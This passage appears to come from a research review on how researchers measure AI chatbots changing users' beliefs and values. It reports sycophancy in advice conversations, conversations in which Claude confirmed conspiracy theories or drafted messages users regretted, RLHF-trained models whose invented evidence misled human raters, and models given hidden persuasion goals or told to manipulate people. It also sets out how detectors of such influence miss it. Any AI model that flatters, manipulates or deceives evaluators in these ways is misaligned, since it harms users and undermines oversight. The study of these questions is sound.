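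The count therefore misses anyone who adopts a new value and is content with it. Such a person has nothing to regret and believes she just sees more clearly what matters. If the woman takes the job because a conversation made her more ambitious, and she approves of her ambition, the transcript will contain no sign of distortion, and neither she nor her partner may ever trace the change to the AI system.

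A case is counted only if the person notices the change, regrets it, and returns to the same chat to say so. To use invented numbers, suppose that conversations change the priorities of 1,000 people. If 200 notice, 50 of those regret the change, and 5 return to say so, the researchers would find 5 cases. If the system then became subtler and only 100 people noticed, they would expect to find 2 or 3 cases, even though it had changed just as many people. A falling rate of actualised distortion could therefore mean that fewer people are changing or that fewer people can tell, so the rate can't serve as a measure of undetected change.

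A distorted belief, by contrast, could count as actualised if the user acted on it, whether or not he regretted it. The researchers describe a group of about 50 conversations in which people accepted conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas that Claude had confirmed, then did things like cancel subscriptions, send confrontational messages and end relationships. Most still believed the ideas when the conversation ended, so the researchers would have missed most of these cases if they had required regret for beliefs too. They could include these cases because an outsider can often judge whether a belief about surveillance is plausible, whereas there is no comparable check for the belief that a career should come first.

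Actions fell in between. In another group of about 50 conversations, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. A typical remark was "it wasn't me". A message can bring an angry reply within minutes, while the chat is still open, but according to the argument from deliberation, the results of a change in general aims come late.

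Regret can also mislead in the other direction, because people may regret a message that was true to their values if it turns out badly. Someone who is rejected after sending a message drafted with Claude may disown it. If the reply had been warm, he might have said that Claude had found the words for what he really felt.

The researchers refined their rules for beliefs and actions using a handful of real cases from conversations that users had rated, but they could find no real case of actualised value distortion on which to test their rule for values. The paper reports user ratings for conversations with that label in a later, larger analysis, so the model did apply it to some. Without confirmed examples, it is hard to know how many of those labels were correct.

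### Approval and change over time

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. If people generally recognized this kind of exchange and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

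Among conversations marked as actualised distortion, those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs still received above-average ratings, but those involving distorted values or actions received much lower ones. This difference partly follows from how the labels were defined, because the value and action labels often depended on regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. It therefore doesn't show that people notice a change in their values more readily than a false belief.

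The ratings are also weak evidence of whether users noticed a change in their values. They don't show how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to decide for themselves, and some people may knowingly want someone else to decide. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, favourable ratings are little indication of whether anyone's priorities changed. These ratings also come only from people who chose to give feedback.

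Developers also use ratings like these to train their systems, so the researchers tested a "preference model", a program that scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected those that the preference model scored highest. Although the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, selecting by its scores on these prompts did not much change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement.

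The same feedback data provide the only evidence of change over time. The share of conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the share also grew within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.

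The people giving feedback may have changed instead. As models make fewer simple errors, fewer users complain about things like failed calculations, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend doesn't establish that Claude was becoming more likely to distort anyone's values.

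### Sycophancy when people ask for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations from March and April 2026. The company started with a random sample of a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% work and careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

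An automated grader marked 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The grader assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

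The company assigned each conversation a single topic, its most prominent one. The woman's question about the job would count under careers if she mostly described the work, and under relationships if she mostly described her partner. What she emphasized might also affect how much the system agreed with her, but the category rates can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of how people present it.

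People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't. This may mean that Claude gives in under pressure, as Anthropic suggests. But one of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude could hardly fail that criterion if nobody challenged it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how Anthropic measured sycophancy.

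Reducing sycophancy may not reduce the problem that Sharma and colleagues studied. Suppose the woman asks whether she is being selfish and Claude bluntly says yes. The company's grader could rate that answer well because it is frank. But if she keeps asking for such verdicts and accepts them, the conversation would count as having potential for distorted value judgements, because Claude has judged her by its standards without asking about hers. To do well on both measures, Claude would have to disagree with her where she has the facts wrong or has heard only one side, but let her decide how much each aim matters.

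Anthropic used its findings to train newer models. When tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says much else had changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. It also says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The 9% and 25% figures describe Claude's behaviour, and the experiments on sycophancy give only limited guidance on how such behaviour affects people's aims.

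### What people see when a system describes their values

Interviews can give some idea of how influence feels to the person concerned, which transcripts can't show. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted for several weeks with "Day", a friendly chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. An AI system then predicted their answers from the chats and explained each prediction, and the researchers interviewed the participants about the results.

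Participants often spotted the AI's mistakes, especially when they could inspect the evidence. One man had rated the importance of wealth at 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, and he laughed at the reasoning. A woman had told the chatbot that she lived as if embarrassed to exist, and the AI concluded that avoiding shame was very important to her. She disagreed because she had been describing how she felt about herself and didn't much care what others thought of her.

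Other participants changed their minds. One had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The AI predicted 2, and explained that he never seemed to think about it. The topic had not come up in his chats, so the AI had no evidence that he didn't value it. Yet he found the explanation convincing: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion over one's own judgement.

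His case is relevant to Chin and colleagues' advice that people write down their goals and compare them with what they think later. He could see his own answer next to the AI's answer and reasons, and he doubted his own. A written record helps only if its author still gives it some weight when a fluent explanation contradicts it.

Some revisions seem reasonable. Another participant had rated caring for nature at 5, and the AI gave her 2. She said she did care about nature but accepted that she was doing little for it, and holding a value is different from acting on it. Others realized they had misread a question. All these people moved towards the AI's view after reading its reasons. Telling who had learned something from who had merely been persuaded would require a closer look at those reasons, and probably a later measurement.

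When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's predictions, 75% preferred the chart based on their answers. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. But *AI and My Values* argues that even when participants could read the AI's reasoning, they could not judge whether an explanation served their interests or a hidden objective. The study had no hidden objective, so it could not test whether participants would have found one.

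These participants also had far more help than an ordinary user, who asks Claude for advice and sees only the advice. The researchers showed them a questionnaire score, a competing score and a written justification for each item, and gave them time to discuss the differences. But the participants were young, and many were starting degrees or careers or moving abroad, so their values may have been less settled than older people's.

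### What observation leaves out

None of these studies had a control group. A user who stops speaking to her father after Claude calls him abusive might have done the same after talking to a friend. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actualised distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or felt attached to it. Those attitudes may make people easier to influence, but people already in trouble may also be more likely both to depend on Claude and to make decisions they regret.

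The two large studies covered only one company's consumer product. That company carried out one study and employed half of the other study's authors. Different systems behave differently and attract different users, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT or to a companion app. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own data.

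The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could easily have missed gradual change. Sharma and colleagues compare such change to the way people "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years later. The rates are also per conversation, so they can't show whether the risk is spread over many users or concentrated in a few who return every day.

Transcripts also contain little about the rest of a user's life. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The others may have asked someone without saying so, or may have had nobody to ask. A transcript doesn't record whether the woman took the job, what her partner said, or whether she would make the same choice again.

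Both research teams want to follow up with users, and Anthropic plans to interview people after they receive guidance. Interviews would reveal what people did next and whom else they consulted. But they would have the same problem as the rule about regret, because a person who is content with her new priorities may sincerely say that the AI changed nothing.

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning volunteers to either a more sycophantic or a less sycophantic version of its system and tracking their values over a long period. Nobody would have to give up AI, but the experiment would not detect an influence that both versions shared.

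## How well evaluators and automated detectors do

A developer that wants to know whether its model changes people's aims can ask people to rate the model's replies, run a classifier over transcripts, or randomly assign people to different systems and compare the groups. Researchers have tried all three methods, but mostly on facts, opinions and manipulative tactics, which are easier to evaluate than changes in values.

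### Human ratings

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring program learns to predict people's ratings and the chatbot learns to write replies that the program scores highly. If the raters overlook a fault, the training may reward it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each short program. They knew which outputs were correct, so they could count how often evaluators approved a wrong one.

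| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with scores based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with scores based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Their wrong answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

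The models were small and are now old, and later work casts doubt on the cause of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that, in the reading task, the scoring program was never given the passage that a question was about. The model was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the answer, so training could reward little except arguments that sounded right.

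Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the two reading setups with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or re-run the other setups. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information intentionally, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, but think flaws in the setup greatly inflated the reported effects.

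Their critique is a good reason not to expect effects this large when training can reward correct answers, but it is less reassuring about questions of value. In the flawed setup, the scoring program couldn't check answers, so it could only score how convincing they sounded. A rater likewise has no passage to consult when the woman with the job offer asks how much her career should matter. Training on ratings of such replies may therefore resemble the flawed experiment more than the corrected one. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Wen and colleagues' measure wouldn't work because it counts approvals of wrong answers, and here no answer is known to be right.

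Other research suggests that higher ratings can accompany less honest replies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked more common.

### Detecting a reversal from the reply alone

A classifier can process far more conversations than human raters can. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for one narrow kind of sycophancy, in which a model reverses its verdict only because the user prefers the opposite one.

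They began by asking 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad. They put each question to each model 30 times and kept it if at least 80% of the answers agreed, which gave the model's usual verdict. In new conversations, the user then stated the opposite preference without giving any argument. A reply counts as a stance reversal if:

verdict in the reply ≠ the model's usual verdict on that topic

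Reversal rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. Across all the models, the rate was 7% for environmental questions but 32% each for questions about relationships and questions about work. The job offer involves both relationships and work.

The classifiers saw only the reply, so they didn't know what the user had written, which model had replied, or what that model usually said. The models had also been told not to mention the user's preference, so the classifiers couldn't look for phrases that referred to it. The best classifier was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Given a reversed reply and an unreversed one, it would rate the reversed one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. No classifier did much better than guessing on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna.

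Two small general-purpose language models judged the replies without training examples and were right 52% and 55% of the time. A current frontier model might do better.

Classifiers also did worse on unfamiliar models. When Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on one family of models and tested it on another, the score comparable to the 70% figure fell from 67% to 60%. Training on nine openly available models worked better, reaching 79% on OpenAI's models, but the researchers still consider detection on unseen models an open problem.

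Reversals are hard to detect partly because they are defined relative to the model's usual view. The same reply praising frequent job changes is a reversal if the model usually disapproves of them and an ordinary answer if it usually approves. An evaluator with access to the model can do much better by asking the neutral question and comparing the answers, as the researchers did to create their labels.

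This kind of detector also needs a clear verdict. Jiang and colleagues excluded excessive praise and emotional validation. Both could strengthen the woman's ambition even if the system never told her whether to take the job. An evaluator could adapt the test to general aims, but it would measure only the model's consistency, not whether its answers change anyone's aims. The paired conversations described earlier have the same limitation.

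### Manipulative tactics and their effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether suspicious tactics in transcripts predict changes in people. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side.

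The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version only the goal and told it not to deceive people. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

| Policy experiments | Replies with a manipulative tactic | People whose view became stronger |
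|---|---|---|
| Model told to use tactics | 30.3% | 56% |
| Model given only the goal | 8.8% | 55% |
| Information cards | Not applicable | 47% |

The last column covers people who started out neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side. An evaluator who counted tactics would have rated the first version more than three times as manipulative as the second, although the two versions strengthened people's views about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. But in the investment experiments, the version told to use tactics strengthened views more often (49% compared with 42%). Counting tactics can therefore show how a model behaves, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model influences people.

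The AI judge was accurate in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of harder ones. Human judgements weren't a reliable standard for the hard cases either. Experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary raters was −0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Selective emphasis on someone's career isn't among the eight tactics, and it would probably be even harder to label.

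A classifier that reads one reply at a time may also miss influence that builds up across several replies. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), simulated users resisted manipulation at first but became more vulnerable as the conversations went on, though real people might behave differently.

### When the target is rare

Even a much better classifier would struggle if harmful influence were rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A classifier catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. The share of its flags that are correct is:

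correct flags ÷ all flags = (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 1,998 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations.

These assumptions are fairly generous. In *Who's in Charge?*, the rate of severe potential for each kind of distortion was below 1 in 1,000. Akbulut and colleagues' figures for their AI judge imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the negative examples, even in clear cases. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) similarly conclude in *Unknown Unknowns* that audits for hidden intentions in AI replies fail unless false alarms are extremely rare.

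A second check can help. If another classifier with the same error rates reviewed all 2,088 flags, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 81 real cases and 40 false ones, so about two thirds of the remaining flags would be right. But two classifiers trained on similar examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, and both might miss a warm, balanced-sounding reply.

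Investigators usually identify false alarms by checking the flagged cases. A bank, for example, can ask a customer whether she made a flagged payment. If an AI developer flags a conversation about someone's career, it can't settle the matter as easily by asking the user, because she may not know whether her aims changed or what changed them.

The share of conversations flagged is a weak way to compare two versions of a model, although it doesn't require knowing which flags were right. If the real rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, the share would rise only from 2.09% to 2.18%. It would rise slightly more if a new model's writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.1%, even if the model did no additional harm.

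### What a randomised comparison can detect

A randomised comparison doesn't depend on recognising influence in a transcript, because it measures the people themselves. Its main limitation is the number of participants it needs. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the approximate number is:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

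Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 requires about 98 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. Rahman and colleagues' experiment had 50 people in each group, which was enough to detect a large immediate shift but far too few to detect a small lasting one.

Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for each person's starting score. If scores at the start and the end correlate at 0.7, the required number falls by about half, to roughly 800 people per group for an effect of 0.1.

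Lasting effects on values could well be this small. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), users of an app designed to improve well-being had more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. A chatbot not designed to change values might have a weaker effect on them.

Even an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations could matter a good deal if it came from one person in ten moving by a full standard deviation while the rest didn't move.

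### A study that could detect lasting change

To test whether using AI for personal decisions changes people's aims over six months, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. Two groups would each discuss their decisions with a different model, and the third would write private notes without using AI, so that all three spent a similar amount of time thinking. Comparing the first two groups would reveal an influence specific to one model, and comparing them with the third would reveal an influence that both models shared.

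At the start, participants would complete a values questionnaire, choose between competing aims in several dilemmas, and explain what words like "loyalty" mean to them. They would also write down which changes in their priorities they would welcome and which they wouldn't. They would repeat the first three measures after one, three and six months, and again two months after the AI groups stopped using the models. Most measurements would take place on days when participants hadn't recently talked with an AI, but a few would take place right after a conversation.

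Questionnaires record only what people report, so the study should also include choices that require giving something up. Participants might divide a real payment between a professional course and a trip with someone close to them. Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments show why such choices are useful. About 40% of people who had talked to the model agreed to sign a petition for the side it promoted, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. For giving up part of a bonus to support the cause, the figures were 15% and 12%, which was not a reliable difference.

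| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Values differ only soon after a conversation | The conversation temporarily brought certain values to mind |
| Values differ on other days, but costly choices don't | People describe themselves differently, or the change is too weak to affect what they do |
| Values and costly choices still differ two months after AI use stops | The AI use caused a lasting change in aims |
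| Both AI groups differ from the third group but not from each other | The two models share an influence |

At the end, the researchers would ask all participants whether, how and why their priorities had changed. They would ask before revealing any results, to test what people had noticed for themselves. They would then show participants their earlier answers and the average effect of the model they had used, and ask whether they endorsed the changes in their priorities.

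People may approve of most changes in themselves, so the researchers would again need the third group's answers for comparison. If 80% of that group endorsed their changes but only 55% of one AI group did, that would suggest the model often changed people in ways they didn't want. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have changed people's standards of approval along with their aims. The researchers could look more closely at changes that participants said at the start they wouldn't welcome but endorsed at the end. Such a change could still be an improvement, and judging whether it was would require one of the reflective standards discussed earlier.

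### The closest existing studies

No developer or institute appears to have published a study that combines random assignment with repeated measures of values over several months. Google DeepMind has run experiments with random assignment and costly choices, and it used the same method for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. But the experiments measured beliefs and decisions in a single session. Their results also differed considerably between India and the other two countries, and results in one of the three subject areas didn't reliably predict results in the others, so these experiments can't replace a test of values.

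Longer trials have measured other outcomes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial that randomly varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users. Distress at being separated from the system rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, and faster when the system sought a relationship. A single session couldn't have revealed that increase. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting, which suggests that a study of values should also test several strengths of influence, not just the extremes.

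*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to use a companion chatbot for three weeks and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked how much participants still used the chatbot or played the games. The study was about people's social lives, but its word games show how to give a comparison group a regular activity. Teng and colleagues did follow up on moral judgements after two weeks, but only on judgements of specific acts.

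### Costs and ethical limits

Many participants would leave during a long study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 439 of them answered the second survey about a year later. At that rate, a study of values would have to recruit about 4,230 people per group to finish with 1,570, or roughly 12,700 for three groups. The people who left might also differ from those who stayed. If those whose lives had changed most were the least likely to answer, the study would underestimate the effect.

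Some people in the third group would use AI anyway. If 30% of them used it as much as the AI groups did, and were affected equally, a true effect of 0.10 would appear as 0.07. The researchers would then need about 3,200 people per group instead of 1,570, before allowing for dropouts. They would also need the developers to keep the same models available for the whole study, or they would be measuring a mixture of versions.

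Consent is difficult because people who know that a study is about changes in their values may watch for those changes or resist them. If researchers conceal the purpose, they may change something important about people who never agreed to it. They could instead tell volunteers that the study might affect their priorities, without saying which ones. The warning would make the study less like ordinary use, but volunteers would at least know what kind of risk they were taking.

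Akbulut and colleagues limited the risk in their experiments by inventing the supplements, investment funds and charities, then explaining this to participants afterwards and testing whether they had understood. Researchers who study changes in values have to work with participants' real aims. Debriefing corrects a false belief that a charity exists, but a participant who learns that a model made her more ambitious may not return to her earlier priorities, and may not want to.

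The risk also depends on which models the researchers use. Volunteers who already ask a popular chatbot for advice take on little extra risk by continuing to use it. Giving people a version designed to shift their aims is harder to justify, particularly for months. An independent board could stop the study if it were harming participants, but the board would have to decide in advance which changes in values count as harm.
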